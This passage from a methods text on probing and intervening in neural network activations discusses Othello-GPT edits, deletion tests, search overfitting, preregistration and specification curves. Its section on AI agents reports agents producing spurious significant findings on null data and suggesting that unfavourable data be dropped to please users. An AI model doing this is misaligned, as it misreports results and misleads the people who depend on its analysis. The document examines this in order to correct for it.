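Errors come in pairs here because each illegal move among the top N displaces a legal one, so an average of 0.10 means that at least 95% of the edited positions had no errors. For erased discs, the figure is at least 99%. A single addition did as well as the gradient method, which has many more ways to succeed by accident.

The edits also worked late in the game, where the network seemed to use shortcuts, cutting the errors from 1.99 to 0.11 on 1,000 positions after move 30. Nanda and colleagues found another readable variable, whether the latest move had just flipped a disc. Subtracting its direction, which should undo the flip, reduced the errors only from 1.69 to 0.49. The network seems to use this variable too, but the edit controls its moves less completely.

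A stronger test changes several squares at once. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that linear edits should combine by addition. If they do, the squares are separate variables that a researcher can set independently. Nanda tried flipping two discs together in one game. This somewhat worked, but the effect was weaker and more fragile than for one disc.

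### Why a successful edit is not proof

The Othello edits show that more than one definition of the target can pass an intervention test. Li's gradient method used a nonlinear probe for black, white and empty. Editing absolute colour this way worked about as well as editing mine and yours, because a nonlinear probe can convert one into the other. Nanda had taken the success of Li's edits as moderate evidence that the network represented the board nonlinearly, which was wrong.

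To tell the two definitions apart, one could take the "black" direction from a probe fitted on black's turns and add it on white's turns. The network should then choose moves as though the disc were black if the code is absolute, or white if it is relative.

Chawla and colleagues found a similar tolerance between games. In their mixed networks, a probe fitted on one game's boards worked nearly as well as the matching probe for editing the other game's boards. This held even for Othello and DelFlank, whose probe directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). A large enough push along a roughly correct direction can change which moves rank highest.

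For numerical targets, the size of the effect is more informative than its direction. Suppose an activation stores r², with r between 0 and 1, and the network uses it to report the distance r. As in the symbolic regression example, the best linear probe for r is 0.1875 + 0.9375r². Raising the activation will increase the reported distance whichever definition the researcher believes. But someone who wants to raise r by 0.2, and trusts the probe for r, will add 0.2/0.9375 = 0.213 to the activation every time:

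| Starting distance | Intended distance | Distance after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.92 |

Edits that treat the activation as storing r² will produce the intended distance each time. The wrong definition makes the edit almost twice as large as intended at short distances, even though the R² values of the two probes differ by only 0.06. Changing the time step in the spring networks was a quantitative test of this kind.

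An edit can also change the output by changing a variable other than the target. Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ = s + n and h₂ = n, where s is the target and n is unrelated to it. A probe with weights (1, −1) computes s as h₁ − h₂. Adding half of this weight vector to the activations raises s by 1 but also lowers n by a half. If the later layers use only h₂, the output doesn't depend on s, yet the edit still changes it. To raise s by 1 without changing n, one has to add (1, 0). The direction for reading a variable can therefore differ from the direction for changing it. In this example, the difference between the average activations for high and low values of s gives the direction that changes s alone, as long as n is balanced between the two groups.

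Nanda noticed that his Othello probe's "empty" direction for a square partly overlapped with the direction that directly raises the network's score for playing there. Adding the "empty" direction could therefore raise the score of that move without changing the network's representation of the board. But that overlap can't explain the later results for erased discs. Erasing a disc also makes some moves elsewhere legal or illegal, and an error rate of 0.02 is too low for the network to have got many of those wrong.

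Finally, an edit may push activations outside their normal range and work through a dormant pathway, as a swap in DAS can. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that adding the difference between two classes' average activations can do this. In their small example, the edit changes the network's answer for one input, but only because it activates a ReLU unit that is inactive for every natural input.

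Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of edit, including DAS, moved activations away from their natural distribution. In experiments with artificial data, they learned rotations on one group of classes and tested them on another. Rotations whose edits moved activations further from the natural distribution were less accurate on the new classes, and the size of this shift accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy. Some shift is unavoidable in Othello, because changing one disc often produces a board that no legal game could reach. It is still worth comparing edited activations with natural ones that have the intended value, and checking whether the edit activates units that are normally inactive.

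### Why a failed edit is not disproof

Researchers often test whether a network needs a variable by deleting the probe's direction. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, they replace the activations h with h − (h·w)w and see whether the network gets worse at its task. If it doesn't, they may conclude that the network doesn't use the variable.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, showed that this conclusion can be badly wrong. If a layer stores the same yes-or-no value in two activations and the probe reads only one, deleting the probe's direction leaves the other copy intact. Jiang trained five types of small network on three tasks, with four runs of each combination. The tasks were computing parity (whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even), tracking a series of permutations, and counting how deeply brackets were nested. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new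 probe on what remained. In 58 of the 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

Deleting one direction reduced the networks' performance on parity and permutations by at most 4.9%. Jiang then repeated the deletion, fitting a new probe each time, until the probes' accuracy fell to chance or 100 of the layer's 128 directions were gone. In nine of the ten combinations of network and task, this removed between 78% and 98% of the network's accuracy above chance. Deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 4%.

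The large effect is unsurprising, because the probed variable was also the answer the network had to give, and in most cases Jiang deleted it at the last layer. But the failure of the single deletion is especially clear here, since the network was certainly using the variable at that point.

A large drop in accuracy after deleting one direction can also mislead. On the bracket task, the transformer lost nearly a third of its accuracy after the deletion, even though a new probe could still recover the depth perfectly. The network depended on that particular direction, but the experiment couldn't show whether it depended on the depth information, because that information was still there.

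Repeated deletion needs a control that removes the same number of random directions. On the bracket task, removing 100 random directions eliminated 59% of the transformer's accuracy above chance, compared with 93% for the probe's directions. With 32 directions, the contrast was much clearer, with losses of 4% and 83%.

One parity run gave a more convincing negative result. After 23 deletions, a new probe performed at chance, but the network still solved the task. The network evidently didn't need a linearly readable copy of parity at that layer, though a nonlinear copy may have survived.

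The number of deletions does not measure how many dimensions a variable occupies. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* with an example like the one above. If a layer stores s and n in separate activations, deleting the probe's direction for s leaves only n, so one deletion is enough. If it stores s + n and n instead, the probe's direction is (1, −1), and deleting it leaves a multiple of s + 2n. When s and n are independent with equal variance, a new probe can still predict s from this with an R² of 0.2, so a second deletion is needed. Yet the two layers contain the same information, because an invertible linear map converts one into the other.

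Jin and colleagues checked that this also happens with finite data and a practical stopping rule. They used 4,000 examples, and their target was an angle, which the probe read as a sine and a cosine. When the layer stored the target separately from the unrelated variables, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs. When they mixed the target with those variables more than slightly, it ran for at least two rounds in all 20 runs.

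They saw a similar effect in V-JEPA2, a network trained on video, using a probe for whether a hand is touching an object. They deleted ten directions from the activations and measured how well a new probe ranked positive examples above negative ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The new probe scored 0.67 when they deleted the directions from the original activations, and 0.78 when they first stretched the activations with an invertible map and then undid the map after the deletions.

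A searcher therefore shouldn't prefer a target because it takes fewer deletions to remove. For a yes-or-no variable, it is often better to delete the direction between the two classes' average activations. Once the averages are equal, a linear probe trained by logistic regression can do no better than guessing. In the example with s + n and n, this takes one deletion. But the averages must be accurate. When Jin and colleagues estimated them from 100 examples in a simulation with 1,024 activations, a new probe still scored 0.88 after the deletion. With 8,000 examples, it scored 0.57.

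Different interventions can also disagree about a variable that the network does use. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a one-layer network to compute a² − b² modulo 113. The network could have added a² and −b², or multiplied a + b by a − b. Probes could read a² and −b² almost perfectly, but not the other pair. A form of DAS gave strong evidence that the network used a² and −b², while erasing the linearly readable information gave only weak evidence. Editing the activations until a probe's output changed had no useful effect for any of the four variables. Lepori and colleagues concluded from a further experiment that such edits mostly change the probe's output without changing the variable in the network.

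An edit may also fail because it covers too few layers. Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers of Othello-GPT to change its moves reliably, perhaps because later layers could still use the old information or undo the edit. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that in Li's experiments, editing a single layer had some effect but editing several worked better. It suggests that the network builds its representation of the board gradually over many layers and uses it along the way. If so, a probe can read the board from one layer even when editing that layer alone doesn't reliably change the moves.

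### An intervention can be overfitted too

A failed edit proves little, so a researcher may keep adjusting the edit until it works. Each change to the layer, the strength, the number of layers or the way of computing the direction is another attempt. If a useless edit has a 10% chance of seeming to work at any one setting, trying five strengths at each of four layers gives it up to an 88% chance of seeming to work at least once.

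In his first edits, Nanda tried strengths from 0 to 16 and switched from layer 4 to layer 3 when an edit didn't work well. He called the interventions the weakest part of his investigation because they were case studies that needed some fiddling. A later test on 1,000 positions provided much stronger evidence.

A researcher can tune an edit safely by treating it like any other search:

1. Choose the layers, strength and direction on one set of inputs.
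2. Tune edits for the rival definitions, and for some random directions, with the same number of attempts.
3. Write down the chosen settings and the output changes that each definition implies.
4. Run all the edits once on new inputs, including some from conditions that played no part in the tuning.

Chawla and colleagues used a design close to this for a network trained on Othello and NoMidFlip, a variant in which only the two outermost trapped discs flip. They had found a few components that seemed to determine which game the network predicted moves for. They learned a direction for each component on one set of move sequences that were legal in both games, then tested edits along these directions on a separate set. They measured the probability the network gave to moves legal only in Othello, as a share of the probability it gave to all moves legal in just one of the games. Without an edit,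 the share was 0.48. Editing towards Othello raised it to 0.68, and editing towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 0.01. As a control, they learned a direction for a similar component that had seemed less important, and editing that component left the share unchanged.

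## Recording and reporting a search, with a worked example

A reader who sees only the winning definition and its scores can't correct for the search that produced it. A report on a search should therefore include:

- the full candidate family, with every layer, sequence position and setting that the researcher could have chosen
- a dated log of every run, including pilot runs, with the reason for dropping each candidate
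- the scores of all the candidates, on the real data and on the controls
- the date on which the researcher froze the definition
- the result on test data that nobody had used before that date, whatever it was

The full scores let readers check things the researcher didn't, such as how close the runner-up was. If several explanations fit equally well, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them, not just one. Conclusions are also easier to bias than scores. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), telling AI agents to look for a result that supported the hypothesis barely changed their estimates but reversed one agent's verdict.

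Readers have to take a freeze date printed in a paper on trust. A hash, which is a short string that a program computes from a file, makes the date easier to check because it changes if anyone edits the file. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) lists a hash for each analysis plan, along with the dates of the freeze and the first run. Corrections go alongside the frozen plan, which stays unchanged. But a hash can't prove when somebody wrote the file. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) reports that its freeze time is recorded only in a private repository, with no independent timestamp. Posting the hash on a public registry would provide one. With board games, the researcher can also generate the final test games after the freeze, using a random seed that nobody could have known beforehand, such as the next day's lottery numbers.

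Plans often have to change, and the record should show how. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) includes the full text of all seven versions of its plan and notes which ones predate the data. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists every prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. A prediction is unscoreable if the measurement failed its validity check. The same label would suit a prediction that relied on an edit to the activations, if the edit never worked well enough to test it.

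### Preregistration

Preregistration means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting the data. Psychologists took it up in response to growing evidence that many published findings were unreliable. One large project, published in 2015, repeated earlier studies and found significant results in only 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the originals.

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) preregistered a study of language models that write one wrong plus or minus sign in an otherwise correct calculation. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the direction to edit and the scores that would count as success. They froze these choices and then tested them on 2,253 new cases. Of the 29 registered checks, 23 passed, and the paper also reports the six that failed. In one model, the edit flipped 13 of 14 wrong signs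 on one of the two tasks. In another, Phi-4, it flipped almost none, although they had located the decision just as clearly. Without a frozen list of models, they could easily have left Phi-4 out.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a template for studies that use language models as experimental subjects. Researchers would register the exact model versions and prompts, along with any rules for changing the design after a pilot. They would also disclose how many prompts and models they had already tried. The equivalent in a probing study would be the number of definitions of the target variable tried before registration.

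Vaccaro argues that the low cost of such experiments is a reason to register them, because it makes long searches easy. This is a reply to Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes as writing that when a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Publishing the code is not enough either, because it reproduces only the choices that the researcher kept.

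Another objection is that researchers can search first and register the winning target afterwards. This does little harm if the final test uses new data, since exploring on some games and testing the winner on others is ordinary data splitting. It does more harm if the researcher explored on the test data, or if the family of candidate targets is so flexible that some member always succeeds. A registered definition can still come from such a family, so disclosing earlier attempts matters more than registering the definition.

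Fishing can also happen across a whole field. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz describes "pre-hacking", in which many teams each register a different design in the hope of a novel result. Every team may follow its plan honestly, but 20 teams testing a nonexistent effect at the 5% level will still produce one false positive on average. If 20 laboratories each register one definition of a target, the candidate family has 20 members, but readers can count them only if the failures are also public, which registration doesn't guarantee. Maziarz cites Van den Akker and colleagues, who found that about half of preregistered psychology experiments failed to report all their registered hypotheses.

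Registration could also discourage exploration, which is how Nanda found the mine/yours labels. Vaccaro proposes letting people explore freely but mark the results as exploratory, then confirm them in a separate registered study. Confirmation is easier in a game such as Othello, where new data are easy to generate, than when the labels come from a survey that nobody can repeat.

### Plots of every specification

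A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results. Researchers often show these results as a specification curve, which plots them from lowest to highest and marks the choices that produced each one below it.

Vaccaro made such a curve for anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull later estimates towards it. Vaccaro combined nine language models with different prompts, questions and analysis rules to produce 2,430 specifications. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6 on the index used, but the models' scores ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher free to choose among the specifications could therefore have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or estimates that moved away from the number.

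Short and colleagues warn against reading too much into these plots. If many specifications share most of their steps, their agreement may reflect only that overlap. The share of specifications that succeed depends on which ones the researcher included, so it is not the probability that the claim is true. They therefore recommend preregistering the multiverse as well.

They also distinguish choices that are merely defensible from choices that answer the same question. This distinction matters a lot for probes, because changing the layer or the regularisation strength gives another measurement of the same target, while changing the target's definition gives a different claim. Bad scores for 39 of 40 definitions are no evidence against the fortieth, so I'd draw a separate curve for each definition and vary only the layers and settings within it.

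Short and colleagues advise against choosing the "best" analysis by the size of its effect, because bias can make an effect larger. Picking the target definition with the highest score is similar, so the score alone can't justify the choice.

### Auditing published claims

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want checking to continue after publication. They begin with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a network. A third paper found that both were partly right and that their methods had made the two accounts hard to compare.

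One proposal is a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results that are too small for a paper. Reviewers would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it, and check whether the hypothesis was registered in advance or came after the results. Researchers who search over target variables could post the definitions that failed, so that other labs would know they had been tried.

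Critics worry that standards will restrict a young field. Lan and colleagues answer that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that passing a checklist shouldn't count as proof of quality. Finding people to do the work may be a bigger problem, since checking other people's results earns little credit. The platform depends on active users, and Lan and colleagues had not yet recruited any.

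### Searches by AI agents

AI agents make long searches easy, and they don't always search neutrally. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. Depending on the agent, 54% to 98% of the reports had a significant p-value. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that, in company product tests, an agent sometimes suggested removing days with unfavourable results when users wanted a positive result.

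Agents sometimes correct for multiple comparisons themselves, but Gunsilius and colleagues found that this doesn't solve the problem, because the list of analyses they correct for also depends on the data. However, an agent can be reset and run again, which a person can't. Their method uses this:

1. Record the agent's chosen analysis and its p-value, u.
2. Draw many smaller samples from the data and run the chosen analysis on each.
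3. Run the agent afresh on samples where that analysis gives a p-value of u or less, and on samples where it doesn't.
4. From these runs, estimate how much more often the agent chooses the same analysis when it looks that good than it does overall. Multiply u by this ratio.

If the ratio is 2.4, a p-value of 0.02 becomes 0.048. In simulations, the correction brought the false positive rate close to 5%. It works only if the agent chooses the same analysis reasonably often, which is unlikely when the agent can invent formulas freely. The correction also accounts only for luck, so an agent that proposes target definitions still needs a fixed family of definitions and a random network to search.

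### Description length as the price of a search

Counting candidates is awkward when they are formulas of different lengths. You can instead penalize each candidate by the number of bits needed to write it down. Naming one of 640 options takes log₂ 640 ≈ 9.3 bits. A formula with 30 symbols drawn from an alphabet of 16 takes 30 × 4 = 120 bits.

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) gives a rule for turning this price into an allowance for luck. If k bits are enough to describe a model, its score on N test items is unlikely to exceed its true score by more than about c√(k/N), where c is a small constant. This follows from the Hoeffding bound used earlier, with 2ᵏ candidates. At 95% confidence, the allowances in percentage points of accuracy are:

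| Choice | Price | 1,000 items | 20,000 items | 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one of 640 options | 9.3 bits | 6.9 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| a 30-symbol formula | 120 bits | 20.8 | 4.6 | 2.1 |

A short formula can get a smaller allowance than a long one from the same search. Suppose the search permits up to 30 symbols, and encoding a formula with L symbols takes 4L bits, plus 5 bits to state its length. On 1,000 items, the allowance is 8.6 points for a three-symbol formula and 21.2 for a 30-symbol one. The researcher has to fix this scheme before the search, or they could assign a short code to whichever formula won.

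Minimum description length is a method for choosing between formulas fitted to the same numbers, such as a probe's output. It adds the bits needed to describe the formula to the bits needed to describe the data given the formula, and picks the formula with the smallest total. The length of the formula matters less with more data because its bits are counted only once, while the savings from a better fit grow with every item. A 30-symbol formula takes 108 more bits than a three-symbol one. If it saves 0.01 bits per item, it saves only 10 bits on 1,000 items, so the short formula has the smaller total. On 100,000 items it saves 1,000 bits, so the long formula has the smaller total. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* defends simplicity as a good strategy for small samples, not as a claim that simple models are more likely to be true.

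This penalty guards only against luck. On a large dataset, a long formula that reproduces the arithmetic of a random network can easily improve the fit enough to offset its 120-bit penalty.

### A constructed example

The network, the search and all the numbers in this example are invented. An eight-layer network has learned to predict legal moves in a game with Othello's rules. Each move in its training text is a single token that names both the player and the square, followed by a comma. A probe can read the activations at either the latest move or the comma after it.

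The researcher wants to know how the network keeps track of whose disc is on each square. Each candidate definition combines a disc's colour at one of five times with one of eight sign rules. The five times are now, one, two or three moves ago, and when a player placed the disc. If the disc was not yet on the board at the chosen time, the definition uses its first colour. The sign either never reverses or reverses every n moves, with n from one to seven. This gives 40 definitions, or 640 options across eight layers and two positions.

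The researcher freezes a plan with these rules:

1. Search on 32 squares and hold out the other 32, keeping equivalent squares on the same side.
2. Score probes on occupied squares only, averaging the accuracy for the two labels so that guessing scores 0.5.
3. Use 20,000 games for selection and generate another 20,000 for the final test after the freeze.
4. Put the two best definitions, each at its best layer and position, through every later test.

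At selection, "who placed the disc" (the original colour with no reversals) ranks first and "mine or yours" (the current colour reversed every move) ranks second.

| Test | Mine or yours | Who placed the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Selection score | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Final score on new games | 0.967 | 0.980 |
| Best score of the whole search, shuffled games | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Best score of the whole search, random network | 0.95 | 0.95 |
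| Same definition's best score, random network | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Floor from simple inputs | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Held-out squares | 0.964 | 0.979 |
| Edits that changed the legal moves as predicted | 94% | 4% |

The final scores almost match the selection scores, so neither definition did well by luck. Both are also far above the best result on shuffled games. (That result is above 0.5 because the player who has just moved tends to have more discs, and shuffling leaves the move numbers aligned.)

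The first random-network line is a reason for suspicion, because an untrained network scores 0.95 in the same search, only three points below the winner. The next line shows that this high score comes from "who placed the disc". Every move token identifies the player, so even a network with random weights preserves a record of who played where.

The best score for "mine or yours" on the random network is only 0.54, so training the network improved it by 43 points, compared with three for its rival. A report that gave only the search's best score on each control would have hidden this difference. "Mine or yours" would also have looked doubtful on this control, because it is less than two points ahead of the best random-network score.

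As suspected, a predictor given simple facts about the moves always correctly predicts who placed a disc, because that information is part of the input. The floor for this target is therefore a perfect score, which the probe can't beat. For "mine or yours", the probe closes about 90% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score.

Both definitions pass on the held-out squares. Passing does not support "who placed the disc", because the input includes the player for those squares too.

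For the intervention, the researcher edits one disc's value and checks whether the network's top moves become the legal moves for a board with that disc flipped. This works in 94% of cases for "mine or yours" and 4% for "who placed the disc". Random directions, tuned with the same number of attempts, work in 2%. The network can evidently use the first variable to decide which moves are legal, but there is no good evidence that it uses the second this way.

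If the plan's fourth rule had sent only the winner forward, the registered result would have been a failure. The researcher could still have proposed "mine or yours" after seeing the table, but would have had to freeze it and test it on new games.
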